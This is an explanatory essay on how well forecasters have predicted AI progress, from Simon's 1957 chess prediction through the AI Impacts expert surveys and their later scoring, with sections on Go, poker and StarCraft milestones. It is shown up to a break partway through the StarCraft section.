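# How forecasters have underestimated AI progress since 2016, and whether it offsets the earlier record of optimism

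## The older record of optimism, and how a forecast is scored

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) are as old as the field, which took its name from a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. Some give a date for a machine that can do everything a person can. Others concern one task, such as beating the world chess champion, or the score AI systems will reach on a particular test by the end of next year. Governments, firms and researchers use such forecasts to decide how soon to prepare. If past forecasts have erred mostly in one direction, readers might be able to correct the next one for that error.

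People disagree about whether AI forecasts tend to be too optimistic or too pessimistic. Critics of "short timelines", the view that human-level AI is only years away, point to many similar promises that failed. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied old predictions for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, had encountered the argument that the field had repeatedly over-hyped itself, so projections at the time were probably too optimistic as well. The news site Axios complained in *AI's promised nirvana is always a few years off* (2025) that AI industry leaders had promised incredible advances within a few years when ChatGPT arrived and were promising the same two years later.

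Defenders answer that since about 2016 most of the errors have been underestimates. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, progress in language models (systems that produce text) surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters (generalists with a proven record in forecasting tournaments) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were mostly slightly too optimistic.

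A forecast is an underestimate, or too slow, if AI reached a milestone earlier or scored higher than predicted. It is an overestimate, or too fast, if AI reached the milestone later, scored lower, or had not reached it by the predicted date. Neither term implies that the outcome was good or bad.

### Simon, Good and Minsky

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, spoke to the Operations Research Society of America. In the talk, published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), he made four predictions for the next ten years. A digital computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it. A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and one would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs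 or statements about them.

The ten-year chess prediction had a deadline of November 1967. As the blog Conversable Economist notes in *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in a six-game match in 1997, almost forty years after the prediction. The mathematician Richard Bellman had objected to the prediction in print within months. In their reply, *Letter to the Editor* (1958), Simon and Newell summed up his charge as "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist".

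Simon's other famous line is that machines would be capable, within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do. Writers often date it to 1965, when Simon reprinted it in a book, but Muehlhauser traces it to an essay of 1960. On its own it looks like a forecast of human-level AI by 1980, and it was badly wrong about what machines could do. The essay was rather good about employment, though. Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage (to remain relatively more productive, even where a machine could do the job) in handling rough physical surroundings, in some kinds of open-ended problem solving and in face-to-face service. In *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, the economist Langlois (2002) reread the essay, which tried to describe the corporation of 1985, and judged that its predictions held up remarkably well.

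I. J. Good, a mathematician and wartime cryptologist, was unusual in giving error ranges with his forecasts. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which meant it would arrive between about 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he named 1978 as the year when machines would take over the hardest problems of science. By 1970 his estimate for an "ultraintelligent" machine was 1994, give or take ten years. His predicted date therefore moved 16 years later between 1962 and 1970, although the comparison is rough because his descriptions of the machine differ a little.

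The most quoted prediction is also the least reliably sourced. Darrach (1970), in *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a *Life* magazine article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being "in from three to eight years", or between 1973 and 1978. Other researchers told Darrach that this was somewhat wishful and that fifteen years was more realistic. Minsky denied having said it, wrote a long rebuttal, and decades later still called the quotation made up. Muehlhauser gives other reasons to distrust the article. It got the robot's name wrong, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and said the robot had the makings of a lunar explorer when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Minsky's 1967 book is better evidence that he overestimated progress, since in it he was convinced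 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

These men may not have been typical of their field. Most early papers on AI contain no forecast of how fast it would advance, and Muehlhauser suspects that researchers with modest expectations had less reason to publish them. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, thought in the early 1960s that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. He also warned that technological prophecies are usually far too conservative, because people assume linear growth where growth is exponential. The earliest survey, from 1972, covered 67 British and American computer scientists. Of these, 27% expected adult human-level intelligence in computers within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later than that. The median respondent therefore expected it by 2022 at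 the latest, which was too early, but far less so than Simon's or Good's forecasts.

### The 95 predictions of Armstrong and Sotala

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 published statements about AI, going back to 1950, rather than a handful of quotations, which can support almost any story. Of the 257 statements, 95 gave some date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint where the predictor had given a range, and then counted the years between the prediction and the predicted date.

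In 34 of the 95 predictions (36%), human-level AI was 16 to 25 years away. This cluster is the origin of, or at least the best evidence for, the saying that AI is always twenty years away. But almost two-thirds of the predictions fall outside that range, and Armstrong and Sotala called the pattern weak evidence of a preference for it. Another folk theory, that predictors place AI just before their own deaths, in time for it to save them, has less support. Only 12 of the 55 predictions that could be tested came within five years of the predictor's expected lifespan.

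Fifteen of the predictions had already failed by 2012, and they had put human-level AI about as many years away as the rest did. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that newer predictions might well suffer from the same biases. They also expected poor performance because people become good judges when they get quick feedback on their guesses, and someone who predicts human-level AI gets none for decades.

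The paper's headline finding that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable predictions has not held up. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data contained no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column that recorded how a predictor had reached a date, so that Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks appeared on both sides of the comparison. Both researchers accepted the correction. When Armstrong regrouped the data, 54% of predictions from people working specifically on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level AI) fell 10 to 25 years ahead, as did 47% of those from futurists, compared with 27% of those from other AI researchers. The habit of predicting dates in that range seems more common among enthusiasts than in the field as a whole.

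The sample is also narrow. Muehlhauser sorted 65 individual forecasts from a version of the same collection and found that about 70% came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, or a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. The collectors found only three forecasts made between 1971 and 1992. After the disappointments of the early 1970s, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, and the boom of the 1980s was mostly about narrow commercial programs. "Decades of failed predictions" is therefore a fair description of the years from 1957 to about 1973, but it fits the later period only loosely.

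### Deep learning and the year 2016

Simon's programs followed rules and search procedures that people had written by hand. Deep learning instead uses a neural network, a very large formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers arranged in layers; "deep" refers to the number of layers. Training repeatedly feeds the network an example, measures how far its output is from the desired one, and adjusts every number slightly in the direction that reduces the error, so nobody has to write down the rules of grammar or describe what a cat looks like. The approach took over AI research in the years after 2012, when a deep network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin.

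Two events make 2016 a natural place to start counting. In March, a deep-learning program called AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go. In May and June, a survey produced forecasts precise enough to check. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the answers of 352 machine-learning researchers, who predicted when AI would be able to do each of 32 tasks. They expected it to do 20 of them within ten years, a period that ended in mid-2026. Starting in 2016 slightly biases the count toward underestimates, because forecasters had famously underestimated how soon a program would win at Go.

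### Dates, scores and probabilities

The tasks in that survey are milestones, meaning single tasks whose first achievement by AI can be dated. The natural error in forecasting a milestone is to get the date wrong. Simon and Newell's forecast for chess was almost thirty years too early.

Researchers compare AI systems by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems, and forecasters can mispredict those scores. For example, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 62% for Cybench, a benchmark of computer-security tasks, while the best result was 82%. That 20-point underestimate equals six months of progress if the score is rising by 40 points a year, but four years if it is rising by five. When the best systems score so close to the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates them, which researchers call saturation,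 even a large difference in ability hardly changes the score.

A "median forecast" can mean the middle answer in a group or, when one person forecasts a date, the year by which that person gives the event a 50% chance. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the most ambitious event in the surveys, arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2016, the surveyed researchers, taken together, gave HLMI a 10% chance within nine years and a 50% chance within 45, so their median was 2061.

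Every forecast also needs a resolution, meaning a ruling on what happened. This is easy for a chess title, but for music of "considerable aesthetic value" it depends on which critics one asks. Respondents to the later surveys estimate when a task will be feasible, which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) defines as the point when one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in under a year if it chose to. Judges may therefore have to decide whether a laboratory could have done something that none has tried.

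When a forecast is a probability, the usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probabilities and the outcomes, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (probability − outcome)²

Suppose a forecaster answers three questions about what AI will do by the end of the year.

| Event | Probability given | Outcome | Gap | Squared gap |
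| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wins a mathematics contest | 0.10 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.81 |
| Passes a law exam | 0.70 | 1 | −0.30 | 0.09 |
| Folds laundry in a home | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.09 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.99, and dividing by three gives 0.33. Lower is better, and answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25, so this forecaster did worse than someone who just did that. The mathematics contest accounts for most of the score. Had AI lost it, the score would have been about 0.06. Squaring removes the sign of each gap, so a Brier score alone cannot show whether a forecaster predicted progress that was too slow or too fast.

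The 10% forecast may still have been right despite its score of 0.81. A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as their stated probabilities imply, so about one in ten of the events they put at 10% should happen. Someone who gives 10% to each of twenty independent events should expect two of them to occur, and has an 88% chance of seeing at least one. A single surprise is therefore only limited evidence against the forecaster. If a rival had said 50%, the event was five times as likely under the rival's forecast, and a reader who had trusted the original forecaster ten times as much should still trust them twice as much. Six surprises out of twenty would be much stronger evidence, since a calibrated forecaster would see six or more only about once in ninety times. Even this assumes that the events are independent. One advance in language models can bring a dozen milestones forward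 together, in which case the dozen misses may be closer to one mistake than to twelve.

If a person's median dates are well calibrated, about half of the events should come early, so one early arrival is not an error, but forty out of fifty would be strong evidence that the dates were too late. The fifty must include events that haven't happened yet, because counting only the milestones AI has already reached leaves out the late ones and makes the forecasts look later than they were. Statisticians call this problem censoring. It has the opposite effect on forecasts of HLMI, because until such machines exist, a forecast can be shown to be too early but not too late.

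## Surveys of AI researchers and the tasks that have come due

Most of the checkable forecasts by AI researchers come from one series of surveys. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran the first in 2016 and repeated it with almost identical questions in 2022, 2023 and 2024. In each round, researchers gave dates or probabilities for AI doing specific tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. Many of those dates have now passed.

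### The respondents and the tasks

For the 2016 round, Katja Grace and her colleagues wrote to 1,634 people who had published in 2015 at NIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 352 replied, or 21%. The invitation left out the survey's content and goals so that people with strong views about AI would have no special reason to answer. Each respondent saw four of the 32 tasks, chosen at random, so only 24 to 52 people made forecasts for each task.

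The 2022 round went to a random half of the recent authors at the same two conferences and drew 738 replies. For 2023, Grace and colleagues invited authors from six conferences and journals and offered them $50 each. They received 2,778 replies from 18,459 working addresses, a response rate of 15%. They also added seven tasks, such as building a website that can take payments, and collected about 250 forecasts for each. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods lists a 2024 round whose results are still to come. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler, Anderljung and colleagues, 2022) reports on a separate survey of machine-learning researchers, conducted in 2019 between the first two rounds, that included some of the same milestones.

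In 2023 Grace and colleagues compared samples of people who did and didn't answer their survey. Researchers in industry were 61% as likely to reply as the average, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely, so the respondents lean towards academics and less-cited authors. This probably makes little difference to the forecast dates, since citation counts had no significant effect on when respondents expected human-level AI.

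The surveys define a task as feasible once a leading laboratory could do it within a year, even if none has tried. Some task descriptions are stricter than their short labels suggest. The laundry task requires a machine to fold "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee", and the history essay has to earn high grades and get past plagiarism detectors.

### Two ways of asking the same question

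Half the respondents estimated how many years it would take for a task to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half estimated the chance that the task would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. Both sets of answers describe how the probability of feasibility changes over time, so two randomly chosen halves should roughly agree.

In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), respondents who gave dates and those who gave probabilities often disagreed. One task was to sort pictures of unfamiliar objects into the right groups. The median respondent who gave dates expected a 50% chance of this after four and a half years and a 90% chance after six and a half. The median respondent who gave probabilities expected only a 50% chance after ten years. For the history essay, the first group's median estimate was a 50% chance after seven years, and the second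 group's was a 25% chance within ten.

The effect is large enough to change what "the experts" predicted. Based on median answers, 28 of the 32 tasks had at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years according to the people who gave dates, but only 16 did according to those who gave probabilities. The published figure of 20 combines both groups, because Grace and her colleagues knew of no clear evidence that either wording gives more accurate forecasts. They fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each respondent's three points and averaged the curves.

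The 2023 answers show the same pattern. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) examines the raw forecasts of when machines could do the whole job of a retail salesperson. The median respondent who gave probabilities put the chance by 2043 at 50%, while about 85% of those who gave dates put the 50% point at 2043 or earlier. Respondents also disagreed widely within each group. The middle half of the probabilities for 2043 ran from 30% to 90%.

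Another change of wording had an even bigger effect. In 2016, asking when machines could do all occupations, rather than all tasks, moved the combined median from 45 years away to 122. Many respondents may have been working out a view on the spot, since settled beliefs probably wouldn't move this much. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, compares them to poll respondents who are more supportive of "gays" than of "homosexuals" serving in the military. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists framing effects among the main limits of expert surveys, along with selection bias and anchoring, which is the pull of a number people already have in mind.

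### Levermore's scoring of the 32 tasks

Levermore (2023) made the first full check of the 2016 forecasts in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*. He used the median answers of the people who gave dates. He compared the forecasts for the first five and a half years after the survey with everything AI had publicly done by February 2023, six and a half years after it. He allowed the extra year because a laboratory could take that long to complete a task once it became feasible.

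He judged that AI had done 10 of the 32 tasks. To find out how many the panel had expected, he estimated a probability for each task from its 10%, 50% and 90% dates and added them up:

4 × 5% + 14 × 15% + 6 × 30% + 5 × 55% + 2 × 80% + 1 × 90% = 9.35

The panel had therefore expected about nine. Sorting Levermore's verdicts by the panel's forecasts gives this result:

| Forecast chance by the cut-off | Tasks | Done by February 2023 |
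| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 10% | 4 | 0 |
| 10% to 49% | 20 | 6 |
| 50% to 89% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 1 |

He then computed a Brier score for the panel's forecasts. The score is 0.19 in the copy of the post on AI Impacts' blog, but 0.21 in the copies on its main website and on the forum LessWrong. To test whether the panel would have done better by being more cautious or bolder, he multiplied or divided every forecast date by 1.2 and by 1.5 and scored the altered forecasts. He also shuffled the dates at random among the tasks for comparison.

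| Version of the forecasts | Blog copy | Website copy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every task 1.5 times later | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Every task 1.2 times later | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| As the panel gave them | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Every task 1.2 times sooner | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Every task 1.5 times sooner | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Dates shuffled among tasks | 0.31 | 0.31 |

The summaries at the top of the posts differ from these figures by a hundredth in places, but this doesn't affect anything important. The verdicts in the website copy give a score of 0.21. If Levermore had ruled the other way on one of the six surprises in the 10% to 49% row, the score would have been 0.19. In both copies, moving all the dates earlier or later makes the forecasts worse. On this evidence, the 2016 panel's forecasts were neither too late nor too early overall.

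A score of 0.19 or 0.21 is better than the 0.25 that anyone can get by answering 50% to everything. But giving each of the 32 tasks a 30% chance would have scored 0.215, almost the same as the panel. The panel seems to have been right about how many tasks AI would do but not very good at picking which ones. Levermore judged the panel more favorably because its real forecasts did much better than shuffled ones, but he reported only one shuffle, which scored worse than the average of about 0.27 over all possible shuffles.

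Levermore's method was also somewhat unfair to the panel. He rounded each forecast down to the nearest probability for which respondents had given a date, so a task given a 10% chance within three years and a 50% chance within ten counted as 10% at the cut-off, although the panel's real figure must have been higher. He thought his shortcuts had raised the score by 5 to 10%, which is too little to change the conclusion.

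The verdicts are a bigger source of doubt. Levermore called them somewhat subjective and gave a 90% range of 7 to 15 for the number of tasks AI had done. If the true number was 7, the panel's forecasts were a little too fast, and if it was 15, they were much too slow. He counted only public achievements, so 10 is probably an undercount. He also described the work as a quickly produced blog post that had not gone through his organisation's usual checks.

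Alexander graded the same forecasts a few months later and reached a similar result. By his count, AI did six tasks earlier than the median date and six later, and only one fell outside the panel's 10% to 90% range. Levermore did not think AI could write the history essay to the required standard by February 2023, but Alexander counted that task as done in 2023, the year the panel had predicted.

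### Text and code ran ahead, games and robots lagged

The even balance hides two errors in opposite directions. By the February 2023 cut-off, the panel had given eight tasks a chance of at least 50%, and AI had failed to do four of them. One was folding laundry and the other three were computer games. Six tasks that the panel had thought less likely than not had happened anyway:

- transcribing accented speech in a noisy room
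- writing simple Python programs from a specification
- answering open-ended factual questions
- giving good answers to questions that have no settled answer
- explaining a program's moves in a game
- producing a realistic video of a scene from a new angle

All but the last involve language or code. Levermore described the same pattern, with AI moving faster than forecast in text generation and coding, and slower in game playing and robotics.

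The language tasks were not independent. The judges Alexander relied on ruled that ChatGPT alone, released in November 2022, completed five tasks on the list, so the six surprises are closer to two or three separate mistakes than to six.

Some of the apparent lag in games may come from a lack of interest. Levermore could only see what laboratories had done, and few have much reason to spend a year on Angry Birds. Lack of interest explains the lag in laundry less well, because a machine that folded clothes as fast as a shop employee would find plenty of buyers. The panel probably did expect too much progress in robotics.

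Moving all the dates did not help because earlier dates would have made the forecasts for language tasks more accurate and the laundry forecast less accurate. Correcting a survey like this for past errors requires a different adjustment for each kind of task.

### How later surveys moved the dates

The best-known forecast that researchers revised as milestones fell was for AI writing a novel or short story good enough for the *New York Times* best-seller list. According to Zhang and colleagues, the 2016 panel gave this a 50% chance by 2059, and the researchers they surveyed in 2019 gave it the same chance by 2034. Zhang's team suggested that the 2019 respondents may have been reacting to the transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, which had recently improved computers' handling of text.

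The size of that revision depends on how one processes the 2016 answers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* gives the 2016 date as 2049, not 2059, and the plain median of the people who gave dates was 30 years, or 2046. The forecast therefore moved by 12, 15 or 25 years. It moved earlier in all three cases, and did so again in later rounds. Alexander puts the 2022 median at 2032, and AI Impacts reported a date of about 2030 from the 2023 survey.

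The journal version of the 2023 survey compares 2016 forecasts for 18 tasks with those from later rounds, and the forecasts for 15 of them had moved later. In Alexander's comparison of all 32 tasks, the typical date slipped by three years between 2016 and 2022. That is halfway between keeping the old dates, which would have meant no slip, and keeping each task the same number of years away, which would have meant a slip of six years. The big exceptions were a bestselling story and two mathematical tasks, whose forecast dates moved 14 to 29 years earlier.

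Alexander suspects that many respondents pick a number of years that sounds reasonable for a hard but possible problem, such as six, and would pick the same number whenever they were asked. This habit caused little error in 2016, when many of the medium-hard tasks were about six years away, but by the summer of 2022 some were only months away. The 2022 panel expected the tasks that ChatGPT completed three months later to take between four and ten years. It also expected AI to become good enough at poker to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, although a program had reached that level in 2019.

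The trend reversed between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. Forecasts moved earlier for 21 of the 32 tasks and later for 11, and the average date came forward by one year. Because the surveys were more than a year apart, the average time expected to remain before AI could do a task fell by about two years. The evidence for individual tasks is weaker, since only seven of the 32 changes were statistically significant at the 5% level, all of them towards earlier dates. The forecast for writing a bestselling story showed the clearest change, about six years, while the forecast for laundry hardly moved.

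### Why early arrivals prove little

Suppose researchers forecast 30 tasks and give each a median of ten years. Suppose also that they are exactly right: each task has the same constant chance of falling in any year, about 6.7%, which adds up to 50% over ten years. Someone who checks after five years should expect to find this many tasks done:

30 × (1 − 0.5^(5/10)) = 30 × 0.293 ≈ 9

All nine completed tasks were done before their median dates, by more than seven years on average. None of the 30 can be late yet, because no median date has passed. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but a reader who looked only at these nine tasks would conclude that the forecasters had badly underestimated AI. After ten years about 15 tasks will be done, and after twenty about 22. Some of the rest will take decades, so once all 30 are done, the average task will have been completed about four years after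 its median date.

Censoring affects any list of AI milestones that fell ahead of schedule, including Alexander's grading of the 2022 survey. He found that nine tasks had come earlier than the panel's median dates and none later, and called it an exceptionally poor round of predictions. But he was writing in 2023, and the earliest median date on the list was 2024, so no task could yet have been late.

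His other evidence against the 2022 panel is better. AI did eight of the nine tasks earlier than the dates by which respondents gave it a 10% chance of doing them. If the panel had been calibrated, about three of the 32 tasks at most should have been done that early, so eight is too many even after allowing for censoring. However, at least three of the nine had already been done when the survey went out, and several others became possible with ChatGPT. The respondents seem to have been out of date about parts of their own field and then to have missed one large advance.

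There are two ways to avoid the problem. The first is to compare the number of tasks AI has done with the sum of the forecast probabilities. Levermore did this and found that AI had done ten tasks, against about nine expected. The second is to select tasks by their forecast dates, whether or not AI has done them. In his data, eight tasks had a median date within the first five and a half years, and AI had done four of them by the cut-off. The probabilities in his sum imply that AI should have done about five of the eight, so the panel's forecasts for these tasks were slightly too early. But eight tasks are too few to be confident, since four out of eight is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 16% to 84%.

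### The ten-year mark

Levermore expected that another five years would roughly double the data. By mid-2026, ten years after the 2016 survey, the median dates for 28 of the 32 tasks had passed, based on the respondents who gave dates. No one appears to have published a new assessment of the full list. Some cases are clear without one, because a task that AI did before its median date was early and a task still undone after that date was late, whatever happened next.

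| Task | Date with a 50% chance | Chance by mid-2026 | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam competition | 2051 | 5% | Done by 2025, early |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2026 | 50% | Done in 2021, early |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2026 | 50% | Done in 2022, early |
| Answer questions with no settled answer well | 2026 | 40% | Done in 2022, early |
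| Fold laundry like a shop employee | Late 2021 | 55% | Not done by February 2023, late |
| Beat the best players at Angry Birds | 2020 | 90% | Not done by February 2023, late |
| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players from screen images | 2021 | 70% | Not done by February 2023, late |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes' practice | 2021 | 40% | Not done by February 2023, late |

One group of respondents gave the dates in the second column, and another gave the probabilities in the third. The "done" years come from Alexander, except for the Putnam, and the "late" verdicts come from Levermore.

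The forecast for the Putnam, a yearly mathematics contest for undergraduates in North America with problems that most entrants cannot solve, has by far the largest error in the table. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, on which the best student had scored 90. The 2016 panel had put the chance of this happening before 2031 at under 10%. The researchers surveyed in 2022 gave a median forecast of 2027, which corrected most of the error.

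Folding laundry is the clearest case outside games in which the panel overestimated AI progress. The panel gave it a 50% chance by the end of 2021, and the people who gave dates were 90% confident of it by 2026. In the 2022 survey, the median forecast moved to 2027, again about five years away.

The table takes four of its eight cases from each side, so it cannot show whether the panel was too slow overall. The probabilities for mid-2026 are a better test. The median chances in AI Impacts' table add up to about 13 tasks out of 32. By Levermore's count, AI had done ten by early 2023, and the history essay and the Putnam bring the total to at least 12. Several of the remaining 20 tasks are in speech and translation, where AI has improved a great deal since 2023. If AI has done at least two of those 20, the respondents who gave probabilities underestimated progress. The respondents who gave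 dates had in effect predicted 18 tasks or more, so they underestimated progress only if AI has done at least seven of the 20.

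## Dated predictions about games, from Go to Diplomacy

In several games, AI took longer than the 2016 panel expected, yet the most commonly cited underestimate of AI progress is about Go. Forecasts about games are hard to score, even though games have winners and losers, because laboratories rarely staged the exact contest that a forecaster had described. The same forecast can therefore seem to underestimate or overestimate progress, depending on how strictly one reads it.

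### Forecasts for Go before AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround territory. Chess programs search through possible moves and replies, then score the resulting positions with a fairly simple formula. In July 2014, the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues explained why this method failed in Go in the IEEE Spectrum article *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?* A player can have more than 250 possible moves at each turn, compared with roughly 40 in chess, and judging who is ahead in a given position is very hard.

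From about 2005, programmers got around the second difficulty with a method called Monte Carlo tree search. The program plays random moves from a position to the end of the game, does this many thousands of times, and counts the wins. If it wins 73% of the random games that begin with one move and 54% of those that begin with another, it explores the first move further. Go programs improved quickly, and by 2014 Crazy Stone had beaten a top professional with a four-stone handicap, meaning it started with four stones already on the board.

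After a handicap match in 2014, a *Wired* journalist asked Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, when a machine would win without a handicap. "I think maybe ten years," Coulom replied, adding that he did not like to make predictions. The journalist thought even ten years might be too optimistic, according to an extract in the blog post *The Mystery of Go* (2014).

The forecast date was more than eight years too late. In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program by Google's DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 without a handicap. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's greatest players, 4–1.

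Coulom's offhand guess was a common one. Bostrom noted in *Superintelligence* (2014) that Go programs were gaining about one dan (a rank in Go) a year, and that at that rate they might beat the world champion in about a decade. Toby Manning, who refereed the match against Fan, recalled in Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat* that Go players had expected to wait another ten years or so. Others expected a much longer wait. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut thought it might take a hundred years. In *How long until a computer beats a pro*, a message to other Go programmers, Hearn described an extrapolation that gave 32 years, although ten seemed more reasonable to him intuitively. In 2015, a few months before Fan lost, a contributor to the forum thread *when do you think computers 9 dan?* guessed some time between 2030 and 2100.

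One expert, Feng-Hsiung Hsu, got the date right. Hsu, who had helped to build Deep Blue, argued in IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007) that a machine could reach world-champion strength within ten years, and AlphaGo beat Lee more than a year before that period ended. He was wrong about the method, since he expected very fast chess-style search to be enough and doubted that Monte Carlo methods would matter much. The *Wired* journalist had cited Hsu's forecast as a reason to distrust Coulom's, because seven of the ten years had passed and professionals still won easily.

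### The six weeks before the match with Lee Sedol

AlphaGo kept Monte Carlo search and added two kinds of neural network. A "policy network" learned which moves were worth considering, first from the games of human experts and then from games against itself. A "value network" learned to estimate the chance of winning from a given position. The search could therefore ignore most of the 250 possible moves and evaluate positions without relying only on random play.

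DeepMind announced the victory over Fan on 27 January 2016, and people revised their forecasts at once. Schaeffer told Scientific American that AlphaGo could reach the top "within a year or two", but that he would bet on Lee Sedol for the March match. Hajin Lee, the secretary general of the International Go Federation, gave each side a 50% chance. AFP's *Game over?* (2016) quoted a statement in which Lee Sedol said he was confident he could win "at least this time".

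These forecasts were still too slow, but only by months. The large errors all date from before DeepMind made its method public. According to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, Go programmers began to consider deep networks in late 2014, several months after Coulom's interview.

### Earlier progress and Google's money

Some of the surprise disappears when one looks at how fast Go programs were already improving. The scale that computer-go.info uses treats one amateur rank as worth one handicap stone, but one professional rank as worth only a third of a stone. A professional of the highest rank then equals an amateur of 9 dan. Bostrom put the best programs of 2012 at 6 dan, so at his rate of one dan a year they would have drawn level with top professionals in

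2012 + (9 − 6) / 1 = 2015

Crazy Stone's handicap gives a later date. Four handicap stones count as three and a half on the same scale, so a program that needed four in 2014 would have caught up in about 2017 or 2018. Either way, the trend pointed to a date within about two years of the real one. Bostrom did not explain how one dan a year led to "about a decade", but counting each professional rank as a full year of progress would give roughly that figure.

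This argument was made in hindsight, when the scale could be chosen to fit the known answer, and the 6-dan rating came from fast games, in which people have little time to think. The trend also fits the date of the victory over Lee better than it fits what came next, because programs went further beyond human players than it implied. DeepMind's ratings put AlphaGo Zero, a successor from 2017, about 3,200 Elo points above the best program of 2012. (A player with a 200-point lead wins about three games in four.) Programs had been gaining roughly 200 points a year, and at that rate the improvement would have taken about 16 years instead of five. Ratings from games between versions of the same program exaggerate such gaps, but probably not by enough to account for the difference.

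Money is the other part of the explanation. For years a few amateurs wrote the Go programs, and at one event in November 2014 the programs ran on two-core laptops. Against Fan, AlphaGo used 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors. The extra hardware during play was not decisive, since a single-machine version won 99.8% of its games against other programs. Google's money also paid for a large team and the computing that trained the networks, and no earlier Go project had either on that scale.

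Two readers who commented on *The Mystery of Go* in 2014 came close to seeing this. One expected success in ten years but thought the date was hard to predict because research budgets for Go were small. The other asked whether anyone had tried deep neural networks with reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), which is much of AlphaGo's method, but guessed that this would not match the best existing programs.

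### Poker

The 2016 survey took place two months after Lee's defeat, so its list of tasks left out beating a Go champion but included other games. One task was to "play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker". According to AI Impacts, the median answer among people who gave dates was three years, or mid-2019. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* gave a combined figure of 3.6 years, or early 2020. The panel was more confident than Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Just Mastered Go, But One Game Still Gives AI Trouble*, which had said earlier that year that computers would struggle to win a World Series bracelet "for a while, at least".

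Poker players cannot see each other's cards, so a program has to bluff and allow for its opponents' bluffs. In January 2017 Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, beat four professionals over 120,000 hands of no-limit Texas hold'em, the form of poker played in the World Series of Poker main event. But it played each of them one-on-one, which is much simpler than playing a full table. In July 2019 Carnegie Mellon and Facebook announced that their program Pluribus had beaten elite professionals at six-player tables. Its opponents included Chris Ferguson, who won the main event in 2000.

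If Pluribus counts, the panel's median was almost exactly right, and Levermore did count the task as done. Pluribus does not fit the wording exactly, though. Main-event tables seat nine or ten, and players keep their winnings and losses from hand to hand, while Pluribus and its opponents started every hand with the same number of chips. Pluribus also aimed for a strategy that nobody could exploit, and did not adapt to take more money from weak players, as a good professional would in a tournament full of amateurs. But luck matters so much in a single tournament that players well below the world's best have won it, so playing "well enough to win" may be easier than beating the professionals who faced Pluribus.

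### StarCraft and Dota 2

StarCraft 2 is a video game in which players build armies and fight in real time on a partly hidden map. The panel forecast when AI could beat the best human players at least half the time "given a video of the screen". The median forecast among people who gave dates was five years, and the combined figure was six, which meant 2021 or 2022. Only 24 people considered this task, the fewest for any task in the survey.

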